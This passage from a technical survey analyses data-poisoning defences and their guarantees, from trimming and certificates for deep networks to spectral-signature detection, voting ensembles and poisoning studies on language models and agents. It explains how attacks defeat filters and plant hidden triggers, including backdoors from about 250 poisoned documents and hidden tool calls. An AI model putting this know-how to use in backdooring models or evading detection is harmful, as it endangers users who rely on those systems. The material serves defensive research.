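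Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, adapted trimming to defend linear regression against poisoning attacks. Their defence, TRIM, receives n clean and εn poisoned points and requires both counts as input. It alternates between choosing points and fitting a model.

1. Choose n of the (1 + ε)n points at random and fit a model to them.
2. Keep the n points with the smallest squared errors under the current model.
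3. Fit a new model to these points, and return to step 2 unless the loss has stopped falling.

Neither choosing the best-fitting points nor refitting the model can raise the loss, and there are finitely many subsets, so the procedure must end. In the experiments it took at most a few dozen rounds.

The bound applies to the best possible combination of model and subset, and the proof is short. The n clean points are one of the subsets that TRIM could choose. The best combination therefore has a loss no higher than L*, the loss of the model fitted to the clean data alone. At most εn of the chosen points are poisoned, so at least (1 − ε)n are clean, and the total loss on these is at most nL*. Their average loss is then at most

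L*/(1 − ε).

The bound is 1.03 times the clean loss at ε = 0.03 and 1.25 times at ε = 0.2. It has an explicit constant and holds for any distribution of the clean data and any placement of the poison.

### What the bound for TRIM leaves out

The bound covers only the clean points that TRIM keeps, and the excluded points may be exactly the ones that the model gets wrong. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the average loss on the kept points must be close to the average over all the clean data if ε is small enough. This does not follow in general, because which clean points TRIM keeps depends on the attack.

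Suppose a hospital predicts drug doses, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 1,000 patients. Thirty of them carry a rare gene and need doses between 0.9 and 1, while the rest need almost none. An attacker adds 30 fake carriers, all with a dose of exactly 0. A model that ignores the gene fits the fakes perfectly, whereas the real carriers' doses vary, so fitting the fakes gives a slightly lower total loss. The combination of model and kept records with the lowest loss therefore includes the fakes and leaves out the real carriers. That model predicts almost no drug for anyone with the gene, though its loss on the other 970 patients is as low as the bound promises.

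The bound also requires the best combination, which TRIM may not find. The first section's example shows this if it uses squared loss and places the poisoned point at −2,000 among 1,000 clean ones. Unless the initial random subset leaves out the poisoned point, the first model has θ = −0.00025. The poisoned point has a squared error of 0.25, and every clean point has one of 1.0005. TRIM discards a clean point, the model does not change, and the procedure stops. Discarding the poisoned point would have given a loss of zero. Jagielski and colleagues scale all features to lie between 0 and 1, which rules out such a distant point, but the alternating procedure can still settle on the wrong subset.

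TRIM did better in experiments than the theory guarantees. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on data about medical doses, loans and house prices, using 1,400 records from each dataset and poisoned shares from 4% to 20%. In the medical data, 20% poison changed the predicted dose of the blood thinner warfarin by at least 139% for half of the patients. Without a defence, the strongest attacks raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 156. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of the clean model's in every test of the two main types of regression. The Huber loss and RANSAC, two standard methods from robust statistics, sometimes did worse than no defence, because much of the poison resembled clean data.

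These attacks targeted learners without TRIM, so the results do not show what an attacker who planned for trimming could do. In the dose example, the attacker exploits the trimming and needs only 3% poison.

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) extends the alternating procedure to other models. It repeatedly selects a fixed share of the points, those with the lowest current loss, and updates the model on them with stochastic gradient steps, so it can run inside ordinary training. The procedure allows a defender to start by fitting all the data, but the poisoned points then influence the first selection. In the one-feature example, starting this way leads directly to the wrong answer.

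Every version of trimming also depends on a guess about the amount of poison. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with guesses from 0 to 10% and found that its effectiveness depends heavily on the accuracy of the guess. If the defender assumes a poisoning rate of 4% but receives 1,000 clean and 80 poisoned points, TRIM keeps 1,038 points, so at least 38 of them are poisoned. If the true rate is 4% and the defender assumes 10%, TRIM keeps 945 of 1,040 points and discards at least 55 clean ones, which may include structure that the model needs.

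## Why the argument breaks for deep networks

A deep neural network has many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them, often the rectifier max(0, z), which replaces negative values with 0. The last layer produces the score. The hinge loss needs only a score, so one can define M and U for a network just as for a linear classifier. M ≤ U(θ) still holds because weak duality does not require convexity. But the link between M and the trained network's error fails, and the calculation of U often fails too.

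### Training can stop above the minimum

M bounds the training loss of a defender who reaches the lowest possible loss on whatever data the attacker leaves. Let Δ be the largest amount by which the final training loss can exceed that minimum, over all attacks. The training loss is then at most M + Δ, and therefore at most U(θ) + Δ, so a defender who could prove a limit on Δ could add that limit to the certificate. For a convex loss, Δ is as small as the solver's tolerance. For a network, no comparable limit is available, because the attacker's points change the function that the defender is trying to minimize.

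The problem already appears in a network with one rectifier and one parameter. Let the score be 2·max(0, θx) − 1, and take the 1,000 clean points from the first section, half at x = 1 with label +1 and half at x = −1 with label −1. A fixed filter keeps every point with x between −100 and 1, whatever its label. The model θ = 1 has zero loss on the clean points and a loss of at most 2 on any feasible point, so at ε = 0.01 the bound is U(1) = 0.02.

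The attacker adds 10 points at x = −100 with the label +1. If training starts from a positive θ, the rectifier outputs 0 for these points, so they have no influence and training ends at θ = 1. If training starts from a negative θ, small gradient steps raise θ only as far as −0.01, where the poisoned points have zero loss and a small move in either direction increases the training loss. At θ = −0.01, the clean loss is 1.01, about 50 times the certificate, and the model misclassifies all 500 points of the +1 class. Without the poison, training from the same start would have passed 0 and reached θ = 1.

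The defender would notice this failure, since the final training loss is also 1.01. The hinge loss is never negative, so wherever training stops, the total training loss is at least the loss on the clean points that survived the filter. A defender who sees a high loss can start again from another θ, but no longer has a guarantee in advance. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge this gap and consider closing it without convexity an interesting open problem. They add that their algorithm may still be useful for generating attacks on non-convex models. The theorem for Sever does cover non-convex losses, but a bad local minimum can satisfy its guarantee.

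### The worst feasible point is hard to find

To compute U, the designer must find the feasible point with the highest loss. For a linear classifier with the sphere and slab filters, this is a convex quadratic program. The loss of a network is neither convex nor concave in its input, so a gradient search may stop at a local maximum. U would then be too low and may lie below M, in which case it is not a valid certificate.

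An exact solver can treat each rectifier as two cases, one where it outputs 0 and one where it passes its input on. With 100 rectifiers there are up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Solvers rule out many combinations without checking each one, but the work can still grow exponentially with network size.

The alternative is to overestimate the maximum, for instance by computing the range of values each unit can take and passing these ranges from layer to layer. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, two units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the score is their sum. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the calculation gives a maximum score of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never both positive. For a point labelled −1, the estimated worst loss is 3 instead of 2. In a deep network, the excess from one layer widens the ranges in the next.

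If the designer overestimates the worst loss by h, U rises by εh. The certificate of 0.07 on MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3 depended on a worst loss of at most 0.23. Overestimating that loss by 1 would raise the certificate to 0.37. Tighter relaxations exist, but they take more computation, and the designer has to repeat the calculation for every θ that the algorithm visits. U is also no longer convex in θ, so the algorithm may return a model whose bound is higher than necessary.

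### A network that fits everything

Suppose now that the designer solves both problems, and that the network is flexible enough to fit any training set. Choose a θ whose score equals the label, +1 or −1, at every clean point and stays between −1 and 1 everywhere else. This model has no clean loss, and no point with any label can cost it more than 2. Therefore

M ≤ U(θ) ≤ 2ε.

At ε = 0.03 the certificate is at most 0.06. The argument requires only that no two clean points share an input but have different labels, and it holds for any fixed filter or none. It would hold even if a coin toss had decided every clean label, in which case every model would have a test error of 50% while the certificate would still be at most 6%.

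The error enters at step (i), which replaces the test loss with the loss on the clean training points. For linear classifiers, Kakade and colleagues' theorem limits the difference between the two by measuring how well the permitted models can match random signs. A network that can match any signs has the highest possible value on this measure, so the theorem no longer gives a useful limit. Real labels are not random, and networks that fit their training data perfectly often do well on new data, but a certificate has to cover an attacker who looks for the exceptions. Many different networks also fit the same data perfectly, and M does not distinguish between them. The network the defender gets depends on the starting point, the order of the data and the step size.

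One response is to stop the network from fitting individual points so closely. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) capped the length of each training point's gradient and added random noise. They argue that a general defence should not rely on deleting points, since poison can be effective even when it closely resembles clean data. In their tests, which included small networks, the method halved the damage from random label changes. It did little against the 2017 attack of Steinhardt and colleagues, which Hong and colleagues consider strong but unrealistic.

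Neural networks may be hard to attack even without a certificate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025) found them significantly more robust than linear models to attacks on average accuracy. It also gives a method for calculating the least poison an attacker needs to make training end at a particular set of parameters. The method covers only one set of parameters at a time, whereas a certificate has to cover every set the attacker could target.

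### Trusted features and a linear last layer

The Dogfish experiments avoided all three problems because the Inception-v3 network stayed fixed and the defender trained only a linear classifier on its outputs, called features. The loss is then convex in the trained weights, and the attacker cannot change how the network computes the features that the filter uses. The certificate is valid as long as the attacker did not influence the data that trained Inception-v3. It may be loose, because the worst feature vector inside the sphere and slab may not correspond to any real photograph.

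In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for an attacker. They trained a linear layer on frozen features to sort the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as birds and trucks. The features came from one of two networks, one trained on the same images without their labels and a larger one trained on the much bigger ImageNet collection. The defender trained on all the clean and poisoned images together.

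Their strongest attacks target a set of bad weights for the linear layer. The attacker looks for poisoned points whose gradients at these weights exactly cancel those of the clean data, which makes the weights a stationary point of training. A more elaborate version, feature matching, first calculates harmful feature vectors and then alters clean images until the network maps them close to those vectors. A penalty limits how far each image moves from the original.

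| Attack at ε = 0.03 | Accuracy, features from CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, features from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Gradient canceling, any image allowed | 60.2% | 53.7% |
| Gradient canceling, images close to clean ones | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| Feature matching, strong penalty | 83.4% | 71.5% |
| Feature matching, weaker penalty | 77.2% | 59.6% |
| Harmful feature vectors inserted directly | 53.1% | 50.0% |

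The unrestricted images looked like noise, and their values were about 100 times larger than those of clean images, so a simple filter would catch them. The last row shows the attacker that a certificate on the features has to allow for, one who can place a vector anywhere in the feasible set. For the CIFAR-10 features, this attacker does roughly three times as much damage as feature matching with the weaker penalty. For the ImageNet features the gap is much smaller, though about 10% of the matched images in that case had unusually large values, which could make them detectable.

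Lu and colleagues conclude that transferring a network to a new dataset is more vulnerable than reusing it on the original one. They also found that models with frozen features are surprisingly robust to a different kind of attack, which makes small changes to every training image. So the theory applies again to the last layer when the rest of the network is trusted, but that layer is still not safe without a filter.

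Many defenders have no trusted network and train the whole model on the data they want to filter, so the poison helps shape the features that the filter uses. The limit on how far poison can drag the center of a sphere filter assumes that the clean points stay fixed. In this setting the poison can also move the features of every clean point, so the limit no longer applies.

### Small groups and hidden triggers

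Even a perfect certificate on average error leaves small groups unprotected. Suppose the error is at most M overall, and a group makes up a fraction p of the test distribution. All the errors could fall within the group, so its error rate is limited only by

M/p.

With the 7% certificate on MNIST-1-7, the limit is 14% for a group that makes up half the data and 70% for one that makes up a tenth. For any group smaller than 7% of the data, the formula gives more than 100% (700% for a group of 1%), so it sets no limit. The calculation does not depend on the model, so it applies to both linear classifiers and networks.

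A backdoor attack goes further, because its trigger need not occur in clean data. The fraction p is then 0, and a bound on average clean error does not limit what the model does when the trigger appears.

Even a linear classifier with two features can have a backdoor. Take the usual 1,000 clean points, at +1 and −1 in the first feature, with the second feature always 0. The attacker adds one point at (−1, 10) with the label +1. The model θ = (1, 0.2) gives it a score of −1 + 2 = 1, so every training point has zero loss. The defender's model must therefore also have zero loss, which requires a score of at least 1 at (−1, 10). This model classifies all the clean data correctly, but it labels any −1 input +1 once the attacker sets the second feature to 10. A filter can prevent this only if it rejects the poisoned point, which lies 10.2 from its class mean. In a dataset with thousands of features,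 a sphere filter may need a larger radius than that.

### Spectral signatures

The attacker's influence over learned features can also help the defender. A trigger reliably predicts the attacker's chosen label, so a network that learns the backdoor is likely to amplify the trigger in its features. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses this to detect poisoned images. Its defence trains a network on all the data, then runs one round of a spectral filter on the features of each label's examples and deletes those with the highest scores. The number deleted is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects. The defence then trains a new network on the remaining data.

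A lemma gives a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let α be the poisoned share of the examples with a given label, and suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned features have a variance above σ² in any direction. If the means of the two groups are at least

σ√(6/α)

apart, then some cut-off exists such that less than a share α of the clean examples lie beyond it and less than a share α of the poisoned ones lie within it. The reasoning resembles the proof that spread limits a shift of the mean. The distance between the groups adds α(1 − α) times its square to the variance along the line joining them. At the required distance, this is at least 3σ², more than either group can contribute by itself, so the direction of greatest variance must lean toward that line. By Chebyshev's inequality, few points of either group then lie far enough from their own mean to be on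 the wrong side of the cut-off.

The condition requires a large separation. Tran and colleagues planted as few as 250 poisoned images among the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a given label, which makes α about 4.8% and the required distance 11.2σ. At α = 1% it would be 24.5σ. They did not try to find the best constants. More importantly, the lemma assumes the separation without proving that training produces it. The method failed on raw pixels, which suggests that the network's amplification is essential. No proof rules out an attack that weakens this amplification.

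In the experiments, 250 poisoned images were enough to make the network misclassify about 90% of test images with the trigger. After the defence, the misclassification rate on those images was within 1 percentage point of a clean network's. For poisoned cars labelled as cats, the largest singular value of the features was 1,884, compared with 1,017 for the cats alone. Robust optimization methods that protect average accuracy did not reliably detect the poisoned images.

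Tran and colleagues suggest that an undetectable backdoor would have to avoid leaving such a trace in the features, which they see as a barrier for attackers. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that got past this barrier. The poisoned images had correct labels and no visible trigger, and their features barely differed from those of clean images. In the test, 100 of the 800 images were poisoned, and the defence was given the class to examine and allowed to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it flagged no poisoned images, and for one pair it flagged almost half of them. Researchers still build on the defence, for example to look for backdoors in models of program code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

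### Can a filter tell a backdoor from a feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no defence can detect backdoors in general. They pasted images of hats onto cat photographs in the ImageNet training set without changing the labels. The trained model then tended to classify any test photograph with a hat as a cat. But a dataset could also contain many cats with hats without any attacker. Some triggers do occur naturally. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", though nobody has tampered with the training data. Without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, a rule that deletes planted patterns has no basis for keeping natural ones.

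Robust statistics relies on distributional assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out that there is almost no formal description of image datasets that could take their place. They identify the assumptions behind the existing defences and a way to violate each.

| Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the network's features | An attacker who designs the poison to keep them together |
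| The trigger is small or has a particular form | A natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data | Poisoned examples with correct labels |
| Features that occur in many examples are enough for good accuracy | Datasets where important features are rare |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input. Its strength is how much adding one more training example with that feature improves the model's output on examples that have it. They tie this assumption to the attack's success. A network does badly on triggered inputs without the poison and well with all of it, so at some point in between, adding one more poisoned example must make a large difference. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and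 there would be no reason for a defence to single out the attacker's.

To measure strength, they trained 100,000 networks for each test setting, each on a random part of CIFAR-10. From these they estimated how much each training example contributes to the output on every other, and then searched for the group of examples that support each other most. They prove that this group is exactly the poisoned set if the backdoor is stronger than every other feature with equally many examples by a margin δ greater than

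2pC√e · n^(1/4),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the size of the training set, e the error of the estimates and C an unspecified constant. With 50,000 images of which 1.5% are poisoned, the factor in front of C√e is about 22,000, so the estimates would have to be extremely accurate. The search itself is NP-hard, and the program that the researchers ran uses an approximate method that the theorem does not cover.

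It nevertheless worked well in all eight of their tests. After the defence, accuracy on images with the trigger was at least 83%, while accuracy on clean images fell by up to about 3 percentage points. Their version of spectral signatures gave mixed results. It raised accuracy on triggered images from only 20% to 31% against one attack with wrong labels and 1.5% poison, but from 42% to 86% against one with correct labels.

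The strongest-feature assumption failed at first in one of the eight settings, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Each random half of the data contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The argument for the assumption guarantees that adding a poisoned example has a large effect at some number of poisoned examples, but that number may differ from the number in the defender's samples. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem. But finding the cause relied on knowing which images were poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

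This argument is less of a problem for certificates for average error, because a filter like the sphere only has to limit the damage that the surviving points can do. It doesn't have to recognize poison. Even if images of cats wearing hats pass the filter, the certificate still holds as long as its assumptions do. To protect against triggers, however, the filter must separate poisoned points from clean ones that may look the same.

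### A fixed number of documents

The guarantees in the earlier sections mostly depend on the poisoning rate ε or the poisoned share α, and improve as either falls. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the share is the wrong measure for simple backdoors in language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

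The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. It did not work with 100. One suggested explanation is that larger models may learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution by clean text. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where an existing model is trained further on a smaller dataset. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

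No theorem in the earlier sections contradicts this, because the models behaved normally without the trigger. A learner that could minimize mistakes directly would make at most ε more errors per clean point because of the poison. If each token of text (roughly a word or part of one) counts as a data point, that is fewer than two additional errors per million for the 13-billion-parameter model, and this bound can hold even if the backdoor works every time. As datasets grow, 250 documents become a smaller share, so any bound that shrinks with ε improves, although the attack is no harder to carry out. A guarantee against such a backdoor has to be stated in terms of the number of poisoned points and has to cover inputs with the trigger.

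Souly and colleagues caution that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, that they studied only simple behaviors, and that they did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than leading systems.

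Later experiments on more complicated behavior gave mixed results. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to make hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. As in the work of Souly and colleagues, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was higher.

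*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a backdoor for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, during the initial training of a model of the same size. With 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after all stages of training, even though the test allowed 32 attempts per prompt. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, about 500,000 documents at the same ratio, the trigger worked on 20%. Each figure comes from a single training run. A better-designed attack might need fewer documents, so a defender cannot treat 50,000 as a safe number.

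## Certificates for networks that do not rely on a filter

The linear certificate bounds the loss at the end of training, and for a neural network nobody can predict which parameters training will end with. Researchers have therefore bounded other things, such as the set of parameters that training can reach or the outcome of a vote among many models. These methods need neither a filter nor an assumption about the clean distribution, but they tolerate much less poison than the ε = 0.3 of the linear certificates, restrict what the attacker may change, or work only for very small models.

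### Tracking every parameter that training can reach

Gradient descent starts from known parameters and changes them a little at each step. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduces Abstract Gradient Training. After each step, this method computes an interval for every parameter, wide enough to contain its value whatever the attacker has done.

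1. Each interval starts with zero width, because the attacker cannot change the initial parameters.
2. For every point in the current batch (the group of points that one training step uses), the method computes the range of gradients the point could have, given the current intervals and the changes the attacker may make to it. In a network, it passes these ranges forward through the layers and then back.
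3. For each parameter separately, it assumes that the attacker has changed the n points that do the most harm, and computes the largest and smallest possible average gradient.
4. It moves the two ends of each interval accordingly and goes on to the next batch.

After the last step, the defender can bound anything that depends on the parameters, including a single prediction, the average loss or the success rate of a trigger.

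The attacker may flip labels, shift inputs by a limited amount or replace points with arbitrary ones. A replacement point can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so in that case the guarantee holds only if training clips every gradient entry to the range from −κ to κ.

In the one-feature example from the first section, suppose the learner uses the hinge loss with κ = 1, starts at θ = 0, and takes steps of size 0.1 using all 1,000 points each time. Every clean point has a gradient of −1, so without poison θ rises by 0.1 per step. If the attacker replaces 10 points, θ rises by between 0.098 and 0.1 per step, and after ten steps it lies between 0.98 and 1. Every model in that interval classifies all the clean points correctly. Without clipping, a replaced point at −2,000 would have reversed the model, but with clipping it has no more influence than an ordinary point.

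The interval becomes too wide as training continues. At θ = 0.98 the clean points still push θ up, but at θ = 1 they no longer do. The method tracks only an interval of possible values, so it applies the strongest upward push to the upper end and the strongest downward push to the lower end. From the eleventh step on, the upper end rises by 0.1 per step and the lower end falls by 0.001. After 100 steps the interval runs from 0.89 to 10, although no attack of this size can move θ outside the range from 0.98 to 1.2. After about 990 steps the lower end reaches 0 and the certificate is lost.

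This is why Sosnin and colleagues often need larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual to get a useful guarantee. Their bounds also loosen as networks get wider or deeper, so they certified mostly small networks, or only the last layers of larger ones. In one experiment, they trained a small network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out one type of abnormality called drusen. They then trained only its fully connected layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen. If the attacker could flip labels but not alter images, the certified accuracy stayed above that of the network before this second round of training until about 600 labels per batch (10%) were wrong.

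Protection against triggers was much weaker. Even with no poisoned training data, the certified accuracy fell below 50% when the attacker could change each pixel of a test image by 0.009.

The budget of 600 changes applies to each batch. If the attacker can concentrate the poison in one batch, the guarantee covers only 600 changes in the whole dataset. The guarantee also applies to a single training run, with fixed initial parameters, data order and settings.

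### Solving the whole training run exactly

The intervals are too wide mainly because the method assumes the attacker can choose the worst case independently for each parameter and each step. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, avoid this by writing the entire training run as one mixed-integer program. The unknowns are the poisoned data, the parameters after every step, and a yes-or-no variable for each decision, such as whether the attacker changes a point or whether a rectifier is active.

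The researchers tested this on 128 points in two interlocking crescents, with a support vector machine that has ten parameters and trains for 14 steps. The attacker could flip one label. The ordinary interval method took 2.2 seconds and gave intervals with a combined width of 339.7. The mixed-integer program took 54 minutes and reduced that width to 15.3. They also trained a model for each of the 128 possible flips and found that each end of every interval was reached by at least one flip, so these intervals could not be narrower.

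With one flip, retraining 128 times is easier than solving the program. With five flips among 100 points there are about 75 million combinations, so the program becomes more useful. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* also includes the test predictions in the program, so its solution is the exact worst-case test error. The formulation covers ReLU networks, but all the experiments use a single linear layer trained on 80 to 320 points, with a time limit of one hour.

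The attack budgets in these experiments are large relative to the data. On the Iris flower dataset the attacker could replace 8 of 80 points, and on a diabetes dataset it could change 50 of 320 labels by up to 0.5. Existing interval and relaxation methods certified 0% accuracy in every setting tested. Exact certification therefore works where these faster methods fail, but so far only on problems much smaller than those the 2017 linear certificate can handle.

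### Many models and a vote

A defender can also limit how many models each training point reaches. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k separate parts, trains one network on each, and classifies each input by a vote of the k networks. A hash function, which computes a number from the point itself, assigns each point to a part, so adding or deleting a point changes only one part and at most one vote.

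Suppose 1,000 networks vote on an image of a handwritten digit, with 700 votes for 7, 250 for 1 and the rest for other digits. Each changed vote reduces the lead of 7 over 1 by at most two. After 225 changes the vote could be tied at 475 each, and the method breaks ties in favor of the lower digit. The prediction is therefore safe against 224 added or deleted points. Altering an existing point counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

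The proof requires only that each network be a deterministic function of its part. To ensure this, Levine and Feizi sort the points before training and fix the random seeds. The certificate holds for any kind of network and any added points, so it needs neither convexity nor a feasible set.

Unlike the linear certificate, the voting theorem also works when the training data may already be poisoned. It holds for any two training sets that differ by at most 224 points, so it does not matter which of them is clean. A defender who gets the vote above from such data knows that the clean data would have produced the same answer, provided the attacker made at most 224 changes. The theorem also covers inputs with a trigger, but it guarantees only the answer that clean training would have given, which is wrong if the trigger also fools networks trained on clean data.

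Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of all ten digits, and against nine added images on CIFAR-10. These budgets are 0.8% and 0.018% of the training data, compared with 30% for the linear certificate on MNIST-1-7.

The certified budgets are small because they depend on the lead in votes. With k networks, the lead is at most k votes, so the method can certify at most k/2 changes. If the parts contain m points on average, that is at most 1/(2m) of the clean data. Tolerating ε = 0.3 would require m below 1.7, so many networks would have to learn from a single example. Certifying 500 changes on MNIST takes at least 1,000 networks, each trained on at most 60 images on average. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn, so its networks need larger parts and the defender can train fewer of them.

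If the attacker can only flip labels, the defender can let every network use all the images but only the labels in its own part of the data. Levine and Feizi used this method to certify at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 600 flipped labels, with over 93% accuracy when there was no attack. On CIFAR-10, they certified at least half of the test images against more than 300 flipped labels.

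If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, these small budgets are close to the best possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting then comes within a constant factor of the limit, provided that the networks use the most data-efficient learner.

Several later methods improve the constant. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) lists Finite Aggregation, which lets the training sets overlap in a structured way, and Run-off Election, which adds a second round of voting. Temporal Aggregation trains the networks on data from different periods and certifies predictions against attacks that start too late or last too briefly.

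Wang and Feizi also found that training many networks need not take longer than training one. They divided the width of each network by √k, because computing time grows roughly with the square of the width. On 1.28 million small ImageNet images, one large network took 5.3 hours to train and 16 narrower ones took 2.9 hours in total. The 16 networks took longer to classify 50,000 images, 119 seconds instead of 15. But with 16 votes, one can certify at most 8 changes, or 0.0006% of the data.

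### Random subsets and noise

Another approach is to train each network on a random sample of the data with random noise added. The attacker's changes affect only some of the networks, and the noise partly hides those changes. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines sampling and noise in one certificate for a single prediction. It uses f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. If poisoning can change the distribution of the noisy training samples only slightly, it can change the networks' votes only slightly.

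Suppose the attacker alters 100 of 10,000 training points, moving each by a distance of at most 1, and each network trains on 50 points drawn at random with replacement. A sample contains no altered points with probability 60.5%, one with probability 30.6%, and two with probability 7.6%. If the defender also adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 to every feature, altering one point in a sample can change the probability of any outcome by at most 0.38, and altering two by at most 0.52. Averaging these limits over all samples shows that the attack can change any label's share of the vote by at most 0.165.

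The leading label could lose that much and the runner-up could gain it, so the prediction is safe if the lead is more than 33 percentage points. Without the noise, the defender would have to assume that one altered point can change a network's answer completely, and the lead would have to exceed 79 points. But the noise also makes the networks less accurate, which shrinks the lead.

The required lead rises to 89 points if the attacker can also use a trigger that moves the test input by a distance of 1. The defender then has to add noise to the test input too, and that input reaches every network, including those whose samples contain no altered point. Rose and Oprea use several divergences, some of which give tighter conditions than the simple one used here.

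Their attacker may alter training points but cannot add or delete any. They trained 10,000 networks on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, because the defender has to estimate the vote shares from a finite number of networks. On MNIST-1-7, more than 45% of test predictions were certifiably correct when 2% of the training images were poisoned, with each image altered by a distance of at most 1 and a trigger of the same size. An earlier defence, which adds noise but trains on all the data, had no certified accuracy when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned.

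A rule that always answered "1" would be right on about half of these test images, whatever the attacker did, so the 45% is less impressive than it sounds. The advantage of limiting the distance also disappears quickly as the limit grows. On MNIST, at a distance of 2, adding noise certified almost nothing beyond what random sampling alone certified.

| Method | What it bounds | Changes allowed | Budget in the experiment |
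|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues, linear model, MNIST-1-7 | Average loss | Adding points that pass an oracle filter | 30 per 100 clean points |
| Sosnin and colleagues, last layer, retinal scans | All reachable parameters | Flipping labels | 10% of each batch |
| *Exact Certification*, linear model, Halfmoons | Worst-case test error, exactly | Flipping labels | 5 of 100 points |
| Levine and Feizi, MNIST | One prediction | Adding or deleting any points | 0.8% |
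| Levine and Feizi, CIFAR-10 | One prediction | Adding or deleting any points | 0.018% |
| Rose and Oprea, MNIST-1-7 | One prediction, with a trigger | Altering images by a distance of at most 1 | 2% |

### Putting a filter in front

A filter could remove the most extreme poison before any of these methods runs. Whether the certificate still holds depends on whether the filter is fixed.

A fixed filter keeps or deletes each point based on that point alone. If two datasets differ by 10 points, their filtered versions differ by at most 10, because the filter treats shared points the same way in both. The voting certificate therefore holds with the same budget. It improves slightly, because points the filter deletes do not count against the budget. However, the filter also deletes clean points, which leaves less data for each network.

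When a filter depends on the data, one change to the dataset can alter its decisions on many points. Suppose a hash divides 60,000 clean points into 1,000 parts, one for each network, and the filter keeps every point whose first feature is within 1 of the average over the whole dataset. The first feature is −1 for 100 points, 1 for another 100, and 0 for the rest. The points differ in their other features, so the hash spreads them over many parts. The average is 0, and the filter keeps every point.

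The attacker adds one ordinary-looking point at −1, and the average drops slightly below 0. The 100 points at 1 are now just over 1 away from the average, so the filter deletes them. One added point has changed the filtered data by 101 points, which may lie in 101 different parts. If the first feature must lie between −2 and 2, j added points can change at most 100 + j points, for any j up to 60,000, because the average can move far enough to exclude only one of the two outer groups. For a vote with a budget of 224, the certificate then covers 124 added points instead of 224. Without a limit on the feature, a single point at −200,000 would make the filter delete all the clean data, and the certificate would cover no added points.

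The defender can avoid the recount by running the filter separately within each part. The voting theorem holds for any deterministic procedure that turns a part into a network, so the procedure can include filtering. An added point can then ruin the filter only in its own part, so it changes at most one vote and the budget stays at 224. The same applies to a spectral filter with a random threshold if the defender fixes the random seed. But each filter then has only about 60 points for estimating means or variances, which is very few for data with hundreds of features.

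Random sampling with noise allows the same solution, which is to put a filter inside each network's training procedure. Filtering before the sampling would cause problems even with a fixed filter, because a tiny alteration could move a point across the filter's threshold. This would add a point to the dataset or delete one, which the theorem of Rose and Oprea does not allow, and the limit on distance would no longer describe the alteration's effect.

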